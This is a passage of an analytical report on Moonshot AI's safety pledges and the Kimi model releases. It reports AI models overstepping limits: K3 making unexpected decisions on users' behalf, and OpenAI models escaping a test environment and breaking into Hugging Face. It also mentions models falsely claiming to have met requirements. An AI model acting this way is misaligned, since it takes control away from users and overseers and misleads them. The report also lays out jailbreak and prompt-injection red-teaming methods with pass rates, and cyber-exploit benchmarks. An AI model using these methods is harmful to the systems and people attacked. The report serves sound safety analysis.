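# Moonshot AI's safety statements, practices and commitments

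## Moonshot AI and the safety pledges open to it

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of large language models and the chatbot and apps that run on them. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded it in 2023. Its investors include the e-commerce group Alibaba. Its legal name in English is Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. Translated lists may instead use its Chinese name, Yuezhi Anmian, or the literal meaning, "the dark side of the moon".

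Since Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot has normally released its main models with open weights, which means it publishes the numbers a model learns in training so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Within days, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions, Scientific American reported. Once the weights were published, other organisations would be able to host the model themselves.

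### Which safeguards survive release

A company that keeps a model on its own servers handles every request, so it can screen prompts and answers with a second model trained to detect, for example, requests for malware. It can also keep logs, notice when an account keeps rewording a forbidden request, and ban the user. If a flaw turns up after launch, it can patch or withdraw the model. These safeguards are not included in the model's weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains in its account of Chinese open models that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model outside the developer's app and API.

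Safeguards stay with a downloaded model if they come from its training, either from what it was taught or from what was left out. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will keep refusing until somebody changes it. But others can feasibly fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their choosing) to bypass these safeguards, a risk central to the case *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes for releasing models in tiers. Knowledge that a model never acquired should be harder to add than a refusal is to remove, since somebody has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. A licence can also forbid misuse, but it can't technically prevent it on someone else's machine.

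A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, so the most important safety decisions for a company like Moonshot come before publication, when it decides what to test for and what result would be bad enough to withhold the weights. A developer can also show some caution in how it times a release. Moonshot planned eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, and *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from the rival developer Z.ai, in September 2026. Outsiders can't tell from either case what finding would have stopped the release. Two voluntary pledges open to Chinese companies relate to that question, one much more directly than the other.

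### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed initially. The only Chinese one was Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has eight numbered points. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment, and to consider outside evaluators' results where appropriate. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They are to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They are also to describe the mitigations that will keep risk below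 the thresholds and the procedure they will follow if a model reaches one. The strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

Companies also promise to keep improving their methods, to assign responsibility and resources internally, to explain what part outsiders play in checking them, and to report publicly on how they carry out the pledge, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They affirm a list of current good practices, including red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

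Some of this wording doesn't suit an open-weight developer well. The clauses on securing weights cover only unreleased ones, so they would protect a Kimi model only until Moonshot published it. The clause on risk assessment is demanding, because companies should consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. Read strictly, a developer about to publish weights could count only mitigations that still work after publication. The pledge applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose best model trails the leaders by some months could argue that it has no frontier model. Each company also sets its own thresholds, and the commitments contain no penalty for breaking them.

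Moonshot was not among the sixteen original signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers tried to recruit more Chinese developers before the summit, but does not name the firms they approached. The list grew once, on 7 February 2025, when the British government added four companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

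As far as the public record shows, Moonshot had not joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by June 2026. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, accounted for all twenty signatories in December 2025, and Moonshot was not one of them. The UK government's official landing page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not show the signatories' names, but in June 2026 the latest entry in its change log was still the update of 7 February 2025.

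### The AIIA commitments

China's own pledge followed seven months after Seoul. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 with 17 signatories. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the text in English. The six points are these:

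1. **Organisation.** Companies name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risk from development through deployment, and adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".
2. **Testing.** They red-team models before each release or update. For large models they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
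3. **Data.** They guard training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples), encrypt operational data, and control access to it.
4. **Infrastructure.** They monitor the hardware and software that run their systems, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare an emergency response.
5. **Transparency.** They disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks.
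6. **Research.** They study the risks of frontier applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

Much of this overlaps with the Seoul text, which Singer thinks directly inspired it, but the pledge sets no red lines. A "baseline" in the first point might become something like a threshold, but signatories do not have to publish it, say what happens when a model crosses it, or hold a model back. The pledge also does not call for a published framework. The lack of red lines weakens the testing clause too, because a model that gives sound medical and legal answers could pass tests on every priority the clause names while being dangerously good at breaking into computer networks. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show that it embraced AI.

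In other places the Chinese text is more demanding. It has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure, and a clause on open-source releases, which the Seoul commitments lack. That clause would be the most relevant to Moonshot, though the word "appropriate" lets the company decide what it requires. The pledge may also matter more in China than its voluntary form suggests. AIIA working groups drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work.

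A revised version appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of research institutions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found the first five points unchanged. The sixth now included a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in high-risk settings and no longer mentioned agents and robots. A new seventh point covered international exchange, but none of these changes added thresholds or a promise to stop.

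A new website launched at the same time listed five more signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. It also described how signatories were carrying out their promises, summarizing 43 common practices that a state think tank had been collecting since March. Concordia AI judged the summaries "relatively generic", without detailed insight into the practices of individual companies, so readers could not use them to check whether a particular developer had red-teamed a particular model.

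Moonshot is on neither the list of 17 nor the list of five. No entry corresponds to its English or Chinese name, even allowing for variations in how companies are named. AGORA's English version, for example, gives DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax by its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. Moonshot's absence is a little surprising because the signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, as one would expect, and also the younger companies closest to Moonshot in size and business: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Searches in Chinese found no list later than July 2025, so Moonshot may have signed since then.

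### Frontier safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments turn on one document, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the elements that the published examples share, among them:

- capability thresholds, at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new protections;
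- security for the model's weights, so that outsiders cannot steal them;
- deployment mitigations, which keep unauthorised users from the dangerous abilities;
- conditions for halting deployment, which apply if a dangerous ability emerges before the protections are ready.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. It tests each new model for that ability at set points. If a model comes close, the company tightens security and builds filters, and it delays the launch if the filters are not good enough by the planned date. With open weights, weight security ends at publication, and filters on the developer's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere. Safety then depends almost entirely on the threshold and the halting condition, so a framework for an open-weight developer would need to define those two more exactly than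 one for a company that keeps its models to itself.

A search on 6 December 2026 found no frontier safety framework from Moonshot, and METR's tracker listed none a year earlier. Moonshot may well have unpublished internal rules. It did state a principle for the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, when it removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers on their safety practices, does not include Moonshot. The institute, an American nonprofit, chose the companies partly from a leaderboard of 11 April 2026, three months before Kimi K3.

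The lack of a framework is hardly unusual among Chinese companies. METR recorded in December 2025 that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had reached the same conclusion that autumn. A 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute marks Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the institute wrote in its July 2026 report that the company "has no published framework". The later finding, which agrees with METR's, is more trustworthy. In the same report, the institute found no framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek, neither of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

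Moonshot has therefore published about as much on safety as its Chinese rivals but promised less than several of them. Some readers may object that the difference in promises matters little if the promises aren't kept.

The record partly supports that objection. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025, but the French developer Mistral, among others, had not. The published frameworks are also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median score. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a promise it has published. Anyone can look up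 the deadline Zhipu missed, but Moonshot never had a deadline to check.

Moonshot could base such a document on a Chinese framework rather than an American competitor's. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a guideline for developers. It includes red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

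### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law imposes some duties on Moonshot regardless of which pledges it signs. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists two filings: one for the Kimi model as a generative AI service, dated 3 November 2023, and one for a language-model algorithm under the rules on synthetic content, dated June 2024. The company last updated the notice on 20 July 2026, four days after it launched Kimi K3, but the notice has no separate entry for K2 or K3, so it does not show what, if anything, the authorities examined in those models. China also has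 binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes along with voluntary standards.

These duties address different risks from those in the Seoul commitments. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese regulators still focus more on information security and compliance with state content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. It also says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If this is true of Moonshot, gaps in the law matter more than they would for a company with its own published safety framework.

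The filing duty also covers only services offered to the public in China, so a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in another country appears to fall outside it. Beijing could have intervened before Moonshot released the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release that officials did not see the open distribution of K3 as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what they checked. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may introduce graded controls on open-weight models.

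## What the technical reports say about safety, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot has published no frontier safety framework, so outsiders rely on the documents released with each model to learn how the company tests its models. The most detailed are the technical reports, which describe how a model was built and how well it performs. Kimi K2's report, dated 28 July 2025, covers safety in a short passage in the post-training chapter and a section at the end of the evaluation chapter. K2 is now an old model, but its report is a useful baseline for judging what Moonshot published later.

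### How Moonshot trained K2 for safety

Post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour and skills through worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Moonshot's researchers, writing as the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, started from prompts that people had written by hand to cover common risk categories such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Three models then turned these into harder tests:

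- An attack model rewrites the prompts over several rounds to get an unsafe answer. It may disguise a request as role-play, fiction or academic discussion.
- A target model receives each rewritten prompt and answers it.
- A judge model reads the exchange, applies a rubric for that kind of task, and labels the attack a success or a failure.

The passage appears among the tasks that trained K2 with automatically checked rewards, so presumably the judge's label set the reward and K2 was rewarded when an attack failed. The team doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't give the number of hand-written prompts, identify the attack and judge models, or report how often attacks succeeded before and after training, so readers can't tell how much the method helped.

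In a second kind of training, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria and learned from its rankings. The team wanted this to teach preferences such as helpfulness, creativity, factuality and safety.

Moonshot released K2 as both a base model and a post-trained model, Kimi-K2-Instruct. The base model had gone through none of this safety work. It would need further training to become a useful assistant, but anyone doing that training would have no trained refusals to remove. The red-teaming results apply only to Kimi-K2-Instruct.

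### The red-teaming of K2

The team used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates adversarial prompts and analyses the responses. Promptfoo calls each type of test a plugin, and the team chose 47 of them in five categories:

- harmful content (9 plugins), such as hate speech and self-harm;
- criminal (11), from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons;
- misinformation (11), which also includes commercial worries such as endorsing a competitor;
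- privacy (5), mostly the exposure of personal data;
- security (11), such as writing malicious code or revealing hidden instructions.

The team combined each plugin with several attack strategies. "Basic" means a plain request, and Base64 is a standard way of encoding text. A prompt injection is meant to override the model's instructions, an iterative jailbreak rewords a request repeatedly, and Crescendo escalates gradually over a conversation. For each combination, the team generated three prompts, or six if the plugin and strategy worked in both English and Chinese.

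People also reviewed the results over several rounds, with the same reviewer handling every case in a test set. This keeps the standard consistent within a set, but the team acknowledges some subjectivity and gives no figure for how often two reviewers would agree.

The table gives K2's pass rates in per cent, rounded to one decimal place. A pass means that the attack failed.

| Category | Basic | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
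|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Criminal | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

K2 resisted plain requests well except in the security category, and it usually did worse when the attacker could adapt. The team ran the same tests on three other open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Under the iterative jailbreak, K2 had the highest pass rate of the four on harmful content, at 92%, followed by Qwen3 at 75%. The team mentions this result but not that, under the same attack, K2 had the lowest pass rate on privacy and tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the lowest on security.

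In the K2 report, Moonshot compared the model with Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, as well as with open-weight models, on coding, reasoning and tool use. On safety, it compared K2 only with the open-weight models, so the results can't show whether K2 was more or less safe than the closed ones.

### What one row of the results can show

The team reports that K2 passed 57.57% of tests in the criminal category under the iterative jailbreak. The category has eleven plugins with six prompts each, or 66 prompts in total. The published rate matches 38 passes out of 66 (57.58%) apart from rounding, so 28 attacks evidently worked. By the same calculation, Qwen3 passed 35 times (53.03%), DeepSeek-R1 17 times (25.76%) and DeepSeek-V3 14 times (21.21%).

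A standard 95% confidence interval for K2's result runs from about 46% to 69%. Qwen3's runs from about 41% to 65%, so the three-prompt difference between them could easily be chance. The intervals for DeepSeek-R1 (17% to 37%) and DeepSeek-V3 (13% to 33%) are entirely below K2's, which is fair evidence that K2 resisted this attack better. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because they treat the prompts as independent, when the prompts come in groups of six on the same kind of crime.

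The row combines copyright violations with chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't show which crimes K2 helped with. Only six of the 66 prompts concern these weapons, and the 28 failures could include all six or none. Even if K2 had passed all six, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39% at the 95% level.

A model can also pass without refusing. The team notes that some prompts may lose their intended meaning after several rounds of rewriting. A model that gives a harmless answer to a garbled prompt gets the same credit as one that recognises a dangerous request and declines it.

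### Severe risks in the K2 report

The evaluation chapter opens by promising "a comprehensive safety evaluation". The evaluation covers a wide range of topics, but it covers severe risks only thinly.

The team tested whether K2 would comply with requests about chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons. The team did not measure uplift, which is how much a model's help would improve someone's chances of building such a weapon. Uplift is arguably the more important measurement for an open-weight model, since a user can train away the refusals and keep the knowledge. Similarly, the prompts on cybercrime and malicious code tested whether K2 would help, but no test had the model break into a network or write a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants).

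The safety section has no test of deliberate deception, such as misleading a developer about what the model has done. The training chapter describes two related checks. While training K2 to follow complex instructions, the team ran an extra check for answers that claimed to have met a requirement but hadn't. It also trained a judge model to detect factual claims that weren't supported by the material K2 had been given. Both checks are sensible, but the report has no figure for how often K2 falsely claimed to have met a requirement.

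Another weakness is the treatment of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. The team writes that some of the plugins involve tool misuse, suit agent models better, and "may have limited relevance" for base language models. This reservation is odd because tool misuse was one of the risks most specific to K2. The report is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence", and the model's training drew on more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 synthetic ones.

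The safety section sets no pass rate below which Moonshot would have withheld the weights. The report also came out after the model, so people were using K2 before outsiders could read the safety results. Its first page is dated 28 July 2025, but it cites K2's position on a public leaderboard on 17 July.

### The releases after K2

Moonshot released three models between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The menu of the K3 launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), links to a blog post for each of the three. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the document may or may not have a safety section.

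| Release | Document | Safety section |
|---|---|---|
| K2 | Technical report, July 2025 | Yes, plus a passage on safety training |
| K2 Thinking | Blog post | Unconfirmed |
| K2.5 | Blog post | Unconfirmed |
| K2.5 | Technical report, February 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| K2.6 | Blog post | Unconfirmed |
| K3 | Launch post, July 2026 | No |
| K3 | Model card, July 2026 | No |
| K3 | Technical report, July 2026 | Unconfirmed; outside notes list a cyber-capability evaluation |

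K2's red-teaming results can't replace tests of its successors. The K2 that Moonshot red-teamed answered without an extended reasoning stage, which K2 Thinking added. Moonshot trained K2.5 on text and images together (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026), so it can receive harmful requests as images, which K2's testers never tried. Outside researchers have since evaluated K2.5's safety.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 with a long post about what the model could do. In one demonstration, K3 designed a small chip in a 48-hour run without human help. Moonshot also says in the post that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Moonshot presents this kernel work purely as an achievement, while several American developers list automated AI research among the dangerous capabilities in their frontier safety frameworks.

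The closest thing to a safety disclosure is one of three limitations listed at the end, headed "Excessive proactiveness". Because training emphasised long and difficult tasks, K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises users who need firm boundaries to write explicit constraints into the model's instructions. The warning is candid, and practical for a company deploying an agent. But Moonshot gives no figure for how often K3 oversteps or how well such constraints work, and it leaves it to users to prevent this.

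Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the reference page for people who download the weights, compares K3 with five rivals on 45 benchmarks. It gives no refusal rate for harmful requests on any of these benchmarks. A footnote does mention refusals on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks. Out of 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, GPT-5.5 refused three, and Claude Fable 5 refused one. Another thirteen of Claude Fable 5's tasks went to a fallback.

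Moonshot disclosed these numbers to make the comparison fairer. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1 points on this benchmark. If each refused task counted as a failure, ten refusals would lower Sol's score by up to 12.5 points, enough to account for the whole gap. The footnote doesn't give a refusal count for K3, so readers can't tell whether K3 attempted every task, or whether a cautious model should have declined any of them.

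The technical report followed on 27 July. Moonshot released it on GitHub together with the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026), so outsiders could not examine it before the weights became available. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) covers the model's design, efficiency, training and test results, but does not mention safety. It describes reinforcement learning in "general, agentic, and coding domains", and any safety training would presumably belong under "general".

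*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, says the K3 report has 47 pages on architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, suggests that the evaluation part may include something relevant to safety, because its summary of K3's results lists "the cyber-capability evaluation" separately from third-party scores. That could mean a test by Moonshot, which would go beyond the K2 report, whose only cyber tests measured willingness to help. But the notes appeared on 29 July, and the phrase might instead refer to the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

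### The K3 licence

Moonshot released the weights under its own Kimi K3 License, which allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model. The restrictions that TechInformed describes are commercial. Some businesses that sell access to the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must display its branding. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives the thresholds:

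- A company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate an agreement.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Both conditions exempt a company's internal use. Neither account mentions a ban on harmful uses. The newsletter compares the licence to Meta's Llama licence, but Meta also binds users to an acceptable-use policy that prohibits, for example, developing illegal weapons. Such a clause would at least give the developer legal grounds to act against a business that tolerated abuse.

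Moonshot could use the clause on separate agreements for a similar purpose, by requiring large hosting companies to screen requests or ban abusive accounts. These companies will run K3 for many users who can't afford the hardware (the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes). The published descriptions of the licence give no sign that Moonshot does this.

### Criticism and replies

Critics mainly complain that Moonshot says much more about what its models can do than about what harm they might cause. Before the weights came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the launch post "talks basically not at all about risks or mitigations". He also noted that the post had no cybersecurity benchmarks, although skill at coding carries over to hacking. According to the same article, Moonshot had not submitted K3 to a voluntary 30-day White House review.

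The complaint is right about the launch post and the model card. K2's report spent roughly two of its twenty pages of main text on red-teaming, and neither K3 document has comparable results. The complaint may not hold for everything Moonshot published, since the cyber-capability evaluation may be the company's own. Mowshowitz also claims that K3 has no visible safeguards against misuse in biology, but this is based on early users' reports, which are weaker evidence than a systematic test.

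Mowshowitz also argues that it would be foolish to depend on safeguards that users of an open-weight model can remove. That could be a reason for Moonshot to spend less effort measuring refusals, but it would also make tests of dangerous capabilities more important. The launch post and model card have no dedicated tests of those capabilities either.

Moonshot seems to have made no direct reply. The news site Forkast reported that the company did not respond to inquiries about the evaluation of K3 or its training. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, offers a more general defence. The newsletter quotes him as saying that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". The same issue includes an example that supports his view. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used the open-weight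 GLM-5.2 to decrypt material they had left behind.

Ng's general defense of open models is a good argument for letting outsiders study K3, but it doesn't address the complaint about reporting. Outsiders can test the weights only after everyone else has them, and they can't reconstruct which tests Moonshot ran before release or what it decided based on the results. The company was more forthcoming about one risk in October 2026, when it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported.

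## The removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, so outsiders could read about the model's handling of hacking before they could download it. The launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 that used substantially more computing power for post-training, which included reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

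### What Moonshot removed

According to the summary of the post in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security-related content in the general data for mid-training, the stage between a model's basic training and its post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the result with a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) trained with that material.

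Maier thinks that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data. That seems generous, because somebody put security tasks into the reinforcement learning, and rewarding a model for solving them trains it in security, whatever the purpose.

K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so removing the hacking data presumably did not erase what K3 had already learned. The removal could slow further gains in hacking ability, but there was little reason to expect it to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than K3.

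China had proposed export controls a week earlier, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The proposal probably did not prompt the removal, since retraining and testing a model of this size takes longer than a week, but Moonshot may have expected such rules.

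### The test and its scores

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test, xdev-bench-hard. According to Maier, it uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, with protections against exploitation switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It solves a task if at least one of three attempts makes the program run code of the model's choosing. Because the flaws are already public, the test mainly measures how well the model can turn a known flaw into an attack.

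The table gives Moonshot's scores, most of which appear in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The third column is a calculation, explained below.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Equivalent out of 21 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 21 | Closed |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 | 19 | Not released |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 | Open |
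| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 | 17 | Open |
| K3 | 33.3 | 7 | Open |

Removing the hacking data lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. The result sounds more impressive as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. That is little comfort to people running vulnerable software, since the released model still exploited about four in five flaws.

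Neither Constantin nor Maier gives the number of tasks, but the scores suggest that the test was small. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with 200 tasks or fewer can produce both 33.3% and 85.7% only if its number of tasks is a multiple of 21. The most likely number is 21, because with 42 tasks every model in the table would have had to solve an even number.

On that assumption, the removal's entire measured effect is two tasks. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 92% for the released model and about 71% to 97% for the unfiltered version. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer than these overlapping intervals imply. But if their results differed only on those two tasks, the unfiltered version would do better on both by chance one time in four. The evidence for an improvement over K3 is much stronger, because the difference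 is ten tasks and K3's interval ends at about 55%, below the other two intervals.

Removing security training should make a model worse at security work, and the scores moved in that direction. But Moonshot's numbers can't establish whether the loss was small or large.

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds could also hide part of the effect. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, a score of 90.5% would mean a 54% chance per attempt and a score of 81.0% would mean 42%, a drop of about 12 points rather than 9.5. An attacker could then make up the difference by trying five times instead of three. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model might never solve some of the four it failed, however many attempts it made.

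Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it, check whether the tasks are representative, or see how the company set up its rivals' models. Maier makes a similar complaint about the comparison with closed models. Even so, few developers publish results for a model with and without a safety measure, and Moonshot did so even though its measure appeared to have only a modest effect.

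### A limit that moves

Moonshot said it removed the hacking data because it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista quotes it. It also wants the hacking ability available in open models to rise progressively, following closed models without overtaking them. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

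Under Moonshot's principle, no ability is too dangerous to release once a closed model has it. A frontier safety framework would instead name abilities that are too dangerous to release without adequate protections, even if other developers' models already had them.

A reasonable argument for such a limit is that if attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one more model does little to protect anyone and hurts users who wanted it for ordinary work. A relative limit also preserves a delay before new capabilities become widely available, which can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before models of similar ability were widely available, and that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

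However, the principle would have permitted most of the open releases that have worried security researchers, because a developer that trails the leaders can comply without doing anything. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in the joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. K3 therefore satisfied the principle easily, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did too. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months before.

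Moonshot did more than its principle required, at least as measured by its own test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100%, so Moonshot could have released the unfiltered version without extending the frontier. Perhaps it wanted a safety margin or was also comparing the model with open models. Assuming the test had 21 tasks, the unfiltered version scored one task above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the filtered version scored one below.

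The principle will allow Moonshot to release more capable models as closed models improve. If Moonshot kept a gap of three months, it could publish weights in March 2027 that matched the best closed models of December 2026. A six-month gap would delay the release until June, but the dangerous ability would still become available. Moonshot mentioned three months only to describe K3.1 Pro and did not promise to keep that gap. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated the general gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

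Progress can also be abrupt. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models have since begun to score above 0%, and Irregular found open-weight models advancing quickly in the same direction. A limit tied to the best closed models would have been 0% on that test a year ago and would be much higher now, though nobody has shown that the abilities the test measures have become safer to release.

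The wording doesn't specify which closed models count. Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits by itself in April 2026, but only selected organisations could use it. If the "absolute frontier" includes restricted models, Moonshot could have published equally capable weights the next day and ended the defenders' head start, whereas it would have had to wait if only public models count. The public-only reading is safer, and Moonshot's remark about models "public" for three months somewhat supports it.

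Attackers cannot use the full capability that a public closed model shows in tests, because its developer can screen their requests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and Moonshot, but the difference is plausible. An open model may therefore increase what attackers can do even if it is weaker than the best closed models. The principle's most serious weakness is that it compares models' capabilities without considering who can use them.

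Finally, xdev-bench-hard is poorly suited to applying the principle from now on. GPT-5.6 Sol has already solved every task, so the test cannot measure further progress by closed models. If a future Kimi also scored 100%, Moonshot would need a harder test to know whether the model had caught up with the frontier or passed it.

### The case for helping defenders

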